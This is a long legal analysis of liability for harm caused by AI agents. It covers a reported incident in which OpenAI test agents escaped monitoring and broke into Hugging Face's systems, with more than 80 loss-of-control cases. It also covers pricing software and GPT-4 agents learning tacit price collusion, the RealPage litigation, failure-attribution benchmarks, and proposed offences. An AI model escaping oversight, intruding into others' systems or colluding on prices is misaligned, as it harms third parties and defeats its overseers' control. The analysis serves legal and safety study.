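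Later that month, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had violated consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California opened an investigation in September and announced its own subpoena on 1 October. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection regulator, was stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Delaware's Department of Justice opened an investigation in early November (Spotlight Delaware, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

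Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, filed the first lawsuit over the intrusion, suing OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. LASST relies on section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted autonomously. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court order to prevent a repeat. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

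California's "knowingly" is easier to prove than the federal "intentionally", and in a civil case LASST needs only to show that its claim is more likely true than not. But LASST still has to prove knowledge, and section 1714.46 doesn't help it do that. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok. OpenAI's own timeline supports part of this claim. It shows that staff knew agents were breaking the rules, but not that anyone knew the agents were inside Hugging Face's computers. LASST may also have to explain why it can sue over an attack on another organisation.

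California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's case on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its testing, which would violate the state's Unfair Competition Law. A company can break that law by making statements likely to deceive people, even if it didn't mean to. The state can therefore compare what OpenAI told the public about its oversight with what happened on 27 June, without having to find anyone at OpenAI who wanted an attack.

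California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses the word "knowingly" to describe OpenAI's decision to develop advanced models without adequate safeguards. It calls the attack itself "entirely foreseeable", which means that OpenAI should have expected it, not that it did. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Ignoring a known warning could be reckless, while missing one is at most negligent. A criminal prosecutor would have to choose between those descriptions, but the state may not have to for these civil claims.

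According to The Next Web's *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the state wants a court order, the surrender of any gains, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the penalties would come to $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court counted every person OpenAI misled, the total could be very large.

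OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer faces. That may be a fair complaint about enforcement, but it is a risky defence for the industry, because a company that says everyone faces a problem admits that it knows about it.

### Whether a repeat would be a crime

Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thinks that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know what its AI agents might do. He told Johnson that after several incidents it is hard to argue that the next one is "not at a minimum knowing". The disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta support at least part of this. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world, so its managers could hardly say next year that they were unaware of the risk.

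After such a warning, a developer would probably be reckless if it restarted the same test with the same weak monitoring, but it might not be if it had isolated its tests properly, watched its agents and stopped at the first sign of trouble, even if an agent escaped again. OpenAI says it has tightened its isolation, monitoring and incident response since July, and a court would want to know how well these changes worked.

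Knowledge requires more than Kajunju suggests, because under the Model Penal Code a person knows that a result will follow only if they are practically certain of it. Large numbers make this less straightforward. If each test run has a chance *p* of leading to a break-in, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one break-in in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each run has a one in 1,000 chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one in 5,000 runs is more than 99%. A developer that knew those figures would be practically certain that its agents would break into something, but would not know what or when. Courts are usually reluctant to treat such statistical certainty as knowledge. A company that builds a long tunnel may be nearly certain that an accident will kill somebody, but we do not say that it knowingly killed the worker who died. The comparison helps a developer less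 if its tests serve no good purpose or if it could cheaply make them safer.

A court that accepted the statistical argument could find that the developer acted knowingly under California's statute. The federal Act would still require intention, and a developer that regards break-ins as an unwanted side effect of testing does not intend them. A second attack could therefore be plainly reckless, and arguably knowing, without being a federal hacking crime.

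The timing of a company's warning also matters. The Next Web reports that California's list of incidents before the Hugging Face attack includes cases involving RubyGems, which distributes software, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. If OpenAI's staff knew about these cases at the time, the July attack was already a repeat. If they discovered them only afterwards, by searching old records, the cases are evidence of poor monitoring but not of awareness.

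Treating every disclosure as notice would discourage developers from searching their records, as Arlen's work on monitoring would predict. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 incidents helps California's case, and OpenAI has that figure only because it looked. A developer that searches less thoroughly will have fewer incidents to report and can more easily say that the next one was a surprise.

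## Harm from AI agents that belong to different companies

OpenAI ran all the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, so there is no doubt about which company has to answer for them. But many multi-agent pipelines have no single owner. Suppose a debt collector runs AI agents on a developer's language model and connects them to a data company's tool that looks up what people owe. A hospital uses the service to chase unpaid bills, but forgets to mention that many of its records are out of date. The tool confuses two patients with the same name, the model treats the tool's answer as certain, and the collector sends the letters without checking anything. A woman who owes nothing then receives a string of threats.

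### Why corporate doctrines stop at the company's edge

The doctrines that make a company guilty all attribute guilt to a single legal person. Respondeat superior attributes an employee's crime to the employer, but not to the employer's customers. Collective knowledge combines only what one company's employees know. If an engineer at the data company knows that the tool confuses names, and a manager at the collector knows that nobody checks the letters, neither company knows both facts. The doctrine can't combine what the two companies know, because the four organisations together are not a single defendant.

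Organisational fault has the same limit. A court can ask whether the collector's systems fell far below a reasonable standard, and then ask the same about the data company, but it can't add their small failures together and convict both of a large one. In the Herald case, the board had authority over the crew and the managers and could have ordered a check of the doors, but nobody has that authority over the four organisations in this pipeline.

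Under the UK's failure-to-prevent offences, a company can be liable for a crime committed by another company that counts as its "associated person". If the data company had knowingly invented debts to increase the collector's income, a large collector would have to prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. But the data company would have to be guilty of fraud, and in this case it made an honest mistake.

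These cases are easier to resolve under civil law. When several careless companies cause one injury, many courts can order any of them to pay the full amount, and that company then has to seek a share from the others. Even so, Mukherjee and Chang think multi-agent systems create an "accountability chasm". In their CreatorBot example, the user and the developer could both deny liability for the copying. The gap is probably narrower for ordinary carelessness, because a court can ask whether the user should have supervised the AI agent more closely.

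### Conspiracy and complicity

Criminal law already has ways to connect people who work for different companies. A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and the charge suits cases in which each person does only part of the work. In *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court held a man guilty of offences that his brother had committed under their joint plan, although he was in prison for some of that time. But he had agreed to the plan, whereas the companies in the debt collector's pipeline agreed only to buy and sell software.

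Complicity covers people who help with a crime, even if they did not plan it. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court required an accomplice to intend to help with the whole crime and to know about it early enough to walk away.

Two conspiracy cases show what this sort of requirement means for suppliers. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), merchants sold sugar and yeast to people who distilled illegal liquor. The Court held that the sales did not make the merchants part of a conspiracy they knew nothing about. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), a drug wholesaler sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed, and encouraged him to buy in bulk. The Court upheld the wholesaler's conviction.

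A data company that sells the same lookup tool to thousands of customers is like the sugar merchants. It would become more like the morphine wholesaler if it saw that one collector was using the tool to demand money nobody owed, and offered that collector a volume discount. Even then, the data company can't be guilty of helping with fraud unless someone at the collector is guilty of fraud. The main exception is for someone who deliberately uses an innocent person to commit a crime, such as a poisoner who has an unsuspecting messenger deliver the poison.

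AI agents can settle on a joint plan, but a criminal conspiracy requires an agreement between people or companies. Contract law differs. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if no individual knew of it or reviewed its terms. The collector might therefore owe the data company money under a deal that their AI agents made overnight, but the deal would not show that anyone had intended a crime.

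### An experiment with pricing software

Price-fixing is a good test of these limits because the offence is the agreement itself. Competitors violate section 1 of the Sherman Act if they agree on what to charge, but not if they merely watch each other's prices and separately decide to charge more, which economists call tacit collusion.

In "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (2020), Emilio Calvano and three other economists tested whether software could learn tacit collusion. They put two simple learning programs in a simulated market where each sold a slightly different product. In every round, each program chose one of 15 prices, based only on the prices in the previous round. The programs could not send each other messages and had no instructions to cooperate. They tried prices at random at first, then increasingly repeated the ones that had earned them the most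 over time.

The economists measured the result on a scale from full competition to a perfect cartel:

Δ = (*π* − *π*ₙ) / (*π*ₘ − *π*ₙ),

where *π* is the average profit the programs earned, *π*ₙ is the profit under competition and *π*ₘ is the profit if they set prices like a single monopolist. The programs typically reached about 0.85. If competition would earn each seller $100 a day and a cartel $150, each program earned about $142.50. The figure fell to 0.64 with three programs and 0.56 with four.

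High prices alone might have meant that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To check, the economists forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both returned to the high price. Cutting prices was therefore unprofitable, which is also what keeps the members of a human cartel from undercutting each other.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, so a real shop using them would have to charge random prices for a long time. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes later found that the result depends heavily on how a program learns. Prices came much closer to the competitive level when a program also learned from what it would have earned at prices it had not chosen.

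But later evidence has mostly strengthened the worry. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had to infer which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how those stations set prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted the software. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in "Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models" (2024) that AI agents running on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level, without the long training that Calvano's programs needed. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went. A court could examine that wording, since a person chose it.

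Criminal law applies easily to price-fixing when people make the agreement and software carries it out. David Topkins, who sold posters online, agreed with rival sellers to fix their prices and wrote code to do it. He pleaded guilty in 2015. If Topkins and his rivals had each independently bought a program that learned to keep prices high, a prosecutor would have had no agreement to prove. The prosecutor would also have had to prove intent, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that a criminal antitrust conviction requires it.

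Tomašev and colleagues propose that operators of future markets for AI agents look for suspicious patterns, such as circular transactions or price-fixing among supposedly independent agents. This could let an operator detect the harm early and stop it, but a pattern in prices looks much the same whether or not anyone agreed to it.

### RealPage and the landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters filed a series of civil lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). The federal government also brought civil claims, suing RealPage in August 2024 and, in January 2025, accusing six landlords of violating section 1 of the Sherman Act (Justice Department, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage,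 Inc. et al*, 2025).

The government alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential information, that RealPage's software used this information to set their rents, and that some of the software's features limited rent cuts. RealPage had also hosted meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information. A court could look for an agreement in what these people did before the software recommended any rent, so the government did not have to argue that the software had agreed to anything.

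Landlords can form such an agreement without speaking to one another. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, demanding that they impose minimum ticket prices on rival cinemas. Each letter named all eight, so each distributor knew that the others had received the same demand. The Supreme Court held that joining the scheme with that knowledge was enough for a conspiracy. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. RealPage would be the hub and the landlords the spokes.

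Using the same software is not enough to make companies liable. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), guests claimed that Las Vegas hotels had raised prices by using a common pricing program. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the guests. Each hotel had bought the program for itself, and the guests did not claim that it pooled the hotels' confidential information.

In November 2025 the government proposed a settlement with RealPage. Under its terms, as the Justice Department describes them, RealPage would have to:

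- stop using competitors' confidential information when the software recommends rents;
- train its models only on confidential data that is at least 12 months old, and not on active leases;
- stop using models that estimate the effect of location for any area smaller than a state;
- remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices;
- stop surveying the market for sensitive information, and stop discussing pricing strategies or trends based on confidential data at its meetings;
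- accept a monitor appointed by the court, and help the government in its case against the landlords.

Under its settlement with the DOJ, RealPage would pay no penalty or damages and admit no wrongdoing, according to WRENews' *RealPage Reaches Settlement with DOJ Over Rent Collusion Case* (2025). Greystar, one of the landlords, separately agreed not to use any pricing algorithm that relies on its competitors' sensitive data. Greystar must accept a monitor if it uses another company's algorithm without the required certification, according to Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Settles Its Algorithmic Price Fixing Case Against RealPage*.

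The renters got money from a settlement fund of $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the court gave final approval in October 2026 without deciding who was right. Other cases continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that several states reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal ends their lawsuits too. A separate case brought by the District of Columbia will no longer go to trial in March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

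The federal terms are sensible for a hub because they separate the information that the landlords had combined, but they would do little about the situation in Calvano's experiment. Two landlords could each run their own AI agent, let it learn from advertised rents, and end up charging more without sharing any confidential data. Renters might lose just as much, but there would be no agreement for a court to find.

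### Dividing responsibility with a formula

Computer scientists have tried to measure responsibility without looking for an agreement. In "Responsibility and Blame" (2004), Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern start from the familiar test of whether the harm would have happened without a party's act. Their degree of responsibility is

1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before that party's act becomes decisive. A candidate who wins a vote by 6 to 5 would have lost if any supporter had switched sides, so *k* is 0 and each supporter scores 1. After an 11 to 0 win, five others would have to switch before one supporter's vote mattered, so each scores 1/6.

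Suppose three companies in a pipeline each have a reviewer who sees a dangerous update before its release, and none of them objects. If one objection would have stopped the update, any reviewer could have stopped it alone, so each scores 1. If two objections were needed, a reviewer's objection would have been decisive only if one of the others had also objected, so *k* is 1 and each scores 1/2.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, instead divides a fixed total among the parties. To calculate it, we list every order in which the three reviewers could fall silent, assuming that each objects until their turn. In each order, one reviewer's silence lets the harm happen. A reviewer's share is the proportion of orders in which they are that reviewer.

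If one objection is enough to stop the update, the harm happens only when the last of the three reviewers fails to object. If two objections are needed, it happens when the second reviewer fails to object. Each reviewer comes last in two of the six possible orders and second in two, so each reviewer's share is 1/3 in both cases.

| | Chockler and Halpern's degree, for each reviewer | Shapley value, for each reviewer |
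|---|---|---|
| One objection would have stopped the harm | 1 | 1/3 |
| Two objections were needed | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| What the number measures | How close the reviewer came to being able to stop the harm alone | The reviewer's share of a fixed total |

The numbers also differ when the parties have unequal roles. Suppose false demands go out only if the collector skips its check and either the model or the lookup tool makes a mistake. If all three things go wrong, the collector could still have prevented the harm on its own, so its degree of responsibility is 1, while the developer and the data company each score 1/2. Under the Shapley value, the collector's share is 2/3 and the other two get 1/6 each.

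Shapley shares always add up to the whole, so they are useful for splitting damages, but they are a poor guide to how badly anyone behaved. If there were 100 reviewers and any one of them could have stopped the update, each one's share would be only 1/100, even though each did exactly what the original three did. Each reviewer's degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's definition would still be 1, which fits Ludwig's point that recruiting more attackers does not make any of them less guilty.

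Neither number measures guilt, because neither depends on what a reviewer knew. A reviewer who took a bribe to stay silent gets the same score as one who had a misleading summary of the update. To account for this, Chockler and Halpern defined a separate "degree of blame", which averages a party's responsibility over the situations that the party thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Degree of blame is closer to how a court thinks about recklessness, but a court would still have to decide which risks were justified and how much blame is enough for a conviction.

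Shapley shares also depend on how the reviewers are divided into companies, even if nobody behaves differently. Suppose two of the reviewers' companies merge, and their reviewers always act together. If one objection was enough to stop the update, the merged company's share is 1/2, down from the 2/3 that the two companies had between them. If two objections were needed, the merged company could have stopped the update alone and the remaining company could not, so the merged company's share is 1.

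### What the companies could have done together

When two objections are needed, a reviewer who is sure that the others will stay silent can say that objecting would have been pointless. All three can say this truthfully. In "Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings" (2019), Meir Friedenberg and Halpern deal with this excuse by assessing the group before its members. A group is more blameworthy the more it could have lowered the chance of harm, and less blameworthy the more this would have cost, including the cost of coordinating. In simplified form, its blame is

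*δ* × (*N* − *c*) / *N*,

where *δ* is the reduction in the probability of harm, *c* is the cost and *N* sets how much cost counts as an excuse.

Suppose any two of the reviewers could have cut the chance of harm from 90% to 10% by objecting together, at a cost of a quarter of *N*. The group's blame is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Friedenberg and Halpern divide this among the members using the Shapley value, which gives each reviewer 0.2. Considering each reviewer alone would have given all of them zero.

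Their method works for any set of people or machines, including strangers. It doesn't require the group to be an agent with judgements of its own, so it doesn't show that the group deserves condemnation in the way a company might. It does show that the reviewers' excuse was flawed because they could have talked to each other.

Companies that share a pipeline often can't coordinate. The data company may not know which model reads its answers, and the developer may never have heard of the hospital. If coordination is practically impossible, *c* rises to *N* and the group's blame falls to zero. A company could then lower its score by avoiding contact with its suppliers, much as directors could protect a company under the identification doctrine by staying out of risky decisions. To prevent this, a court would have to take into account what the companies could have done earlier to make contact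 possible, such as agreeing on where to report errors.

### Finding where a failure began

To use any of these formulas, an investigator has to know what each AI agent did and what would have happened if it had acted differently. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can work this out from a system's logs. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer practical research questions. An algorithm designed 126 of the systems, and people designed the other, a team of five AI agents called Magentic-One.

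Three experts read the logs and identified the AI agent responsible for each failure and that agent's "decisive error". This is the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success, assuming the later steps then went right. This took them 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers and discussed these until they all agreed.

Language models did much worse. The best method for naming the responsible AI agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the decisive step was right 14.2% of the time. For Magentic-One, no method found more than 9% of the decisive steps.

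Results have since improved a great deal. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, had one AI agent turn the log into a diagram of which steps relied on which earlier ones, and another follow the diagram back from the failure. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, checked the points where one AI agent used another's work. In one failure, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that were farthest apart. The next AI agent misread Braintree as Quincy, and others repeated the mistake. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, trained a small model to recognise decisive errors from a language model's internal activity as it read the log.

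| | Right AI agent, systems designed by algorithm | Right step, systems designed by algorithm | Right AI agent, Magentic-One | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakish and colleagues | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Jin and colleagues | Not reported | 45.4% | Not reported | 33.3% |

Much of the progress comes from better language models. Bakish and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5 identified 46.4% of the decisive steps in the algorithm-designed systems from the raw log alone. The Magentic-One part contains only 58 failures, so the three methods differ there by about two failures.

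Scores are much higher when researchers cause the failures by inserting an error into a run. Jin and colleagues reached 91.4% on Who&When Pro, a benchmark of this kind, after training on other failures from it. But lawsuits would be about failures that nobody planted, and scores on those are still poor.

Blame is hard to assign partly because some failures have no single right explanation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked three experts to mark every faulty step in 289 logs without trying to reach agreement. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one might think that an AI agent should have searched the web, while another thought it reasonable to write a program instead. The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are by marking defensible answers wrong. Having several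 defensible answers helps engineers, who can fix several faults at once, but it makes prosecution harder, because a defendant can call an expert who honestly blames somebody else's AI agent.

These benchmarks also set an easier problem than a court would face in a dispute between companies. The task is to name the AI agent at fault, but the fault could lie in the developer's model, the deployer's instructions or a supplier's tool. In the Who&When systems designed by algorithm, every AI agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o, so naming one does not show whether its developer or its deployer was at fault. The methods also use a log of the whole run, but when one company's AI agent passes work to another's, each company may keep only its own records.

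The definition of a decisive error also tends to shift blame towards the company that made the first mistake and away from a later company that should have caught it, because it picks the earliest mistake and assumes that the later steps would have gone right. In the debt collector's pipeline, it might point to the lookup tool, although the collector sent threats without checking anything. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) suggests that researchers could extend the approach to failures with several interacting causes, which would suit the law better. For now, the methods can help an investigator decide where to look, but they can't replace rerunning the system and questioning the people who built it.

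### Treating a collective of AI agents as a firm

If nobody can tell which company's AI agent caused a harm, a legislature could make the whole collective liable. Tomašev and colleagues point out that corporate law already holds a firm liable as a single legal entity, without dividing the blame among its employees. They suggest creating similar legal and technical structures for collectives of AI agents. The woman who received the threats could then sue one defendant, and the companies behind it could argue afterwards about how much each should pay.

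A defendant needs money to pay damages, and AI agents own nothing. Tomašev and colleagues would require an AI agent to deposit a stake before it takes on high-consequence work, and to forfeit the stake if it behaves maliciously or negligently. They also want insurance whose premiums rise with the risk. Suppose four companies put $1 million into a collective whose AI agents then cause $50 million of harm. If only the collective is liable and it has no insurance, the victims recover two cents for every dollar they lost, and the companies keep whatever they earned from the agents' work.

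Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned of this in "Of, for, and by the people" (2017), an article about legal personhood for AI. They argued that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability. Ordinary companies also limit their owners' losses, but they normally have directors and employees whom a court can punish. Tomašev and colleagues want to tie every AI agent to a verified legal owner, so that its actions can always be traced to a person or a company. This would help victims find the owner, but it wouldn't settle whether the owner has to pay.

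A firm-like status could also weaken antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984) that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other, because they are really one business. If rival landlords' pricing agents formed a single legal entity, the landlords might argue that it had merely set its own prices. That argument would probably fail, because the Court held in *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010) that football teams were capable of conspiring through a company set up to license their logos, since the teams remained separate businesses with separate interests. A statute that created the new entity would have to preserve this rule.

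Convicting such an entity would achieve little. A collective that forms for one task and dissolves an hour later is more like a letterbox company than like P&O, because it has no management to reform and usually no judgements of its own to condemn.

The case for making a collective of AI agents a legal entity is stronger if doing so adds a defendant without removing any. The general partnership is an existing model. People who run a business together for profit can form one without meaning to, and in most US states it is a legal entity whose partners are each liable for all its debts. On similar terms, victims could sue the collective and recover whatever it could not pay from the companies behind it. That would be harsh on a data company that had sold a single lookup for a few cents, so a legislature might limit full liability to companies that controlled the pipeline or shared in its profits.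 These rules would determine only who pays the victims, and to convict one of the companies, a prosecutor would still have to prove that the company itself had committed a crime.

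## New offences and duties proposed for AI companies

Under current American law, a company whose AI agents hack a stranger's computers may have committed no crime if nobody at the company intended it. Scholars and legislators have proposed several ways to change this, and the table sets out the main ones as legal rules. Of these, legislatures have so far enacted only the safety framework laws.

| | Failure to prevent AI harm | Hawley–Murphy bill | Strict civil liability | Safety framework laws |
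|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | The company's AI system causes serious harm | An AI agent's hacking causes damage or loss | An advanced AI system causes harm | A large developer doesn't publish safety rules, or breaks its own |
| Fault to prove | None | For operators, knowledge and some form of recklessness. For developers, a lack of reasonable safeguards | None | Usually none |
| Defence | The company proves that it took reasonable precautions | None announced | Careful conduct is no defence | The company kept its promises |
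| Penalty | Conviction, with a fine still to be set | Criminal penalties and damages | Damages | In California, up to $1 million per violation |

### A crime of failing to prevent harm by AI

Darryl Slabe, who led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences as a policy adviser in Australia, has adapted the UK's offence of failing to prevent fraud. As Slabe (2026) explains in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, the prosecution would have to prove that:

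1. an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, whatever the system may have known or intended;
2. the defendant developed and deployed the system, which includes using it internally.

The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the harm. If the Hugging Face intrusion had met the threshold, prosecutors would not have needed to find an OpenAI employee who intended a break-in.

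Slabe prefers this offence to Diamantis's proposal to treat a company's AI system like an employee. The system's acts would then be the company's own, so good safeguards would be no defence. A court would also still have to find a guilty state of mind, which Diamantis would infer from a pattern of harmful conduct, but Slabe thinks the pattern may be hard to prove. A prosecutor would also have to show that what the AI system did met the definition of an existing crime, whereas Slabe's offence requires only harm and a connection to the company's system.

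If the offence doesn't require an underlying crime, prosecution is easier, but the offence could also cover harms that aren't wrongful. A offence of failing to prevent fraud avoids this problem because fraud is already a crime. But an AI agent that finds a shop cheaper suppliers may put a rival out of business, and nobody should be prosecuted for that. The statute would therefore have to list the harms that count, such as deaths, injuries and break-ins.

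Setting the threshold is also difficult, and Slabe doesn't suggest a figure. He writes that the damage in the recent incidents was contained, so a threshold of $10 million might exclude the intrusion that prompted his article. A threshold of $10,000 could turn many ordinary software faults into crimes.

His second element also leaves a gap if the defendant must have both developed and deployed the language model. In the debt collector's pipeline, one company developed the model and another deployed it, so neither would be covered. Changing "and" to "or" would fix this, and each company would have to defend its own precautions. That would avoid the problem of adding up faults across companies, but it could put a small supplier on trial for a harm it barely influenced.

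Slabe argues that American law already contains the principles he needs. The Supreme Court has twice upheld convictions of senior officers for violations they had not personally committed, in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975). But Park, the president of a supermarket chain that had rats in a warehouse, was fined only $250. Slabe accepts that the Court expects proof of fault when the penalty and stigma are severe, which is one reason he allows a defence. His other example is the federal crime of wilfully failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, which was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. It shows that Congress will punish a failure of compliance, but prosecutors must prove that the failure was wilful.

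### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would instead amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act through their AI Agent Accountability Act. They announced the bill on 1 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that day that the senators had introduced it, but *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse, 2026) reported the next day that they planned to.

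The bill would make operators liable for knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). It would also make developers liable for failing to implement reasonable safeguards if they knew, or had reason to know, of their system's capabilities.

It matters a great deal whose recklessness the operator's rule refers to. There are at least three possibilities:

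- The AI agent must be reckless. A court would then have to decide whether the agent was aware of a risk, though the law does not recognise an AI agent as having a state of mind.
- The operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause damage. This is how a Taiwanese report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes the rule. Prosecutors would rarely be able to prove it, and on the evidence so far they couldn't prove it against OpenAI.
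- The operator must be reckless in deploying the agent. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan this way, with AI companies liable for reckless design.

The third version would do the most good because, unlike the current Act, it would cover a manager who knowingly risks a break-in. But it would still require one person to have been reckless, unless the bill also lets courts combine what different employees knew.

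The developer's rule is stricter, because "had reason to know" is a negligence standard. Every developer of a leading model now has reason to know that its model can hack, and OpenAI was measuring that ability in July. Nearly every case would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Unless the bill changes the usual burden of proof, prosecutors in a criminal case would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the safeguards were unreasonable, which makes this rule easier on companies than Slabe's.

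The main drawback is that a careless developer could be convicted under the same statute as a deliberate hacker. If a criminal used a general-purpose model to attack a bank, the model's developer might also be guilty because its safeguards were too weak. A separately named offence would describe the developer's wrong more accurately. 葉 reports Murphy as saying that executives could even go to prison, and the law should require more than negligence for that penalty.

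### Paying for harm without proof of fault

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes making developers of the most advanced AI pay for the harm it causes even if they were careful. According to Slabe's summary, Weil puts developing such AI in the same class as keeping wild animals. American courts already impose strict civil liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

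In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), Weil argues that negligence law focuses on whether a developer skipped a particular precaution. Courts rarely ask whether the developer should have built the system at all. Nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced systems reliably safe, so a developer can take every recognised precaution and still put others at serious risk.

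Suppose a developer expects to earn $20 million from releasing a system that, after every reasonable precaution, will do $30 million of harm on average. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays nothing for that harm and releases the system. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $10 million, so it has a reason to wait or to invent a new precaution.

Strict liability alone fails if the harm is so large that no developer could pay for it. Weil would therefore add punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a type of failure has

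- a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 million of ordinary damage;
- a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe.

The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 trillion ÷ 10 million = $100,000. To collect this in advance, a court would add $100,000 ÷ (1/100) = $10 million to the damages in each case of ordinary harm. On average, the developer would then pay for the catastrophe as well as the ordinary harm.

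The arithmetic is sound, but a court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. This punitive award is also ten times the ordinary damages, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards at or above that ratio will be constitutional.

Slabe sympathises with Weil's proposal where compensation is the main aim, but he worries about applying strict liability in criminal law. Moving nuclear waste serves one purpose, so little is lost if strict liability discourages some of it, but AI has much wider benefits. The same concern applies to civil liability, because a developer that pays for all the harm its system does but receives only part of the benefit may withhold a system worth having. A government could address this with subsidies, but would then have to judge which systems deserve them.

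Other proposals are more modest. LaCasse reports that Paul Ohm recommended limiting strict liability to serious physical injuries and deaths, which would exclude the Hugging Face intrusion. Ohm also suggested letting consumers sue AI developers and deployers for cyberattacks under the federal hacking statute. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

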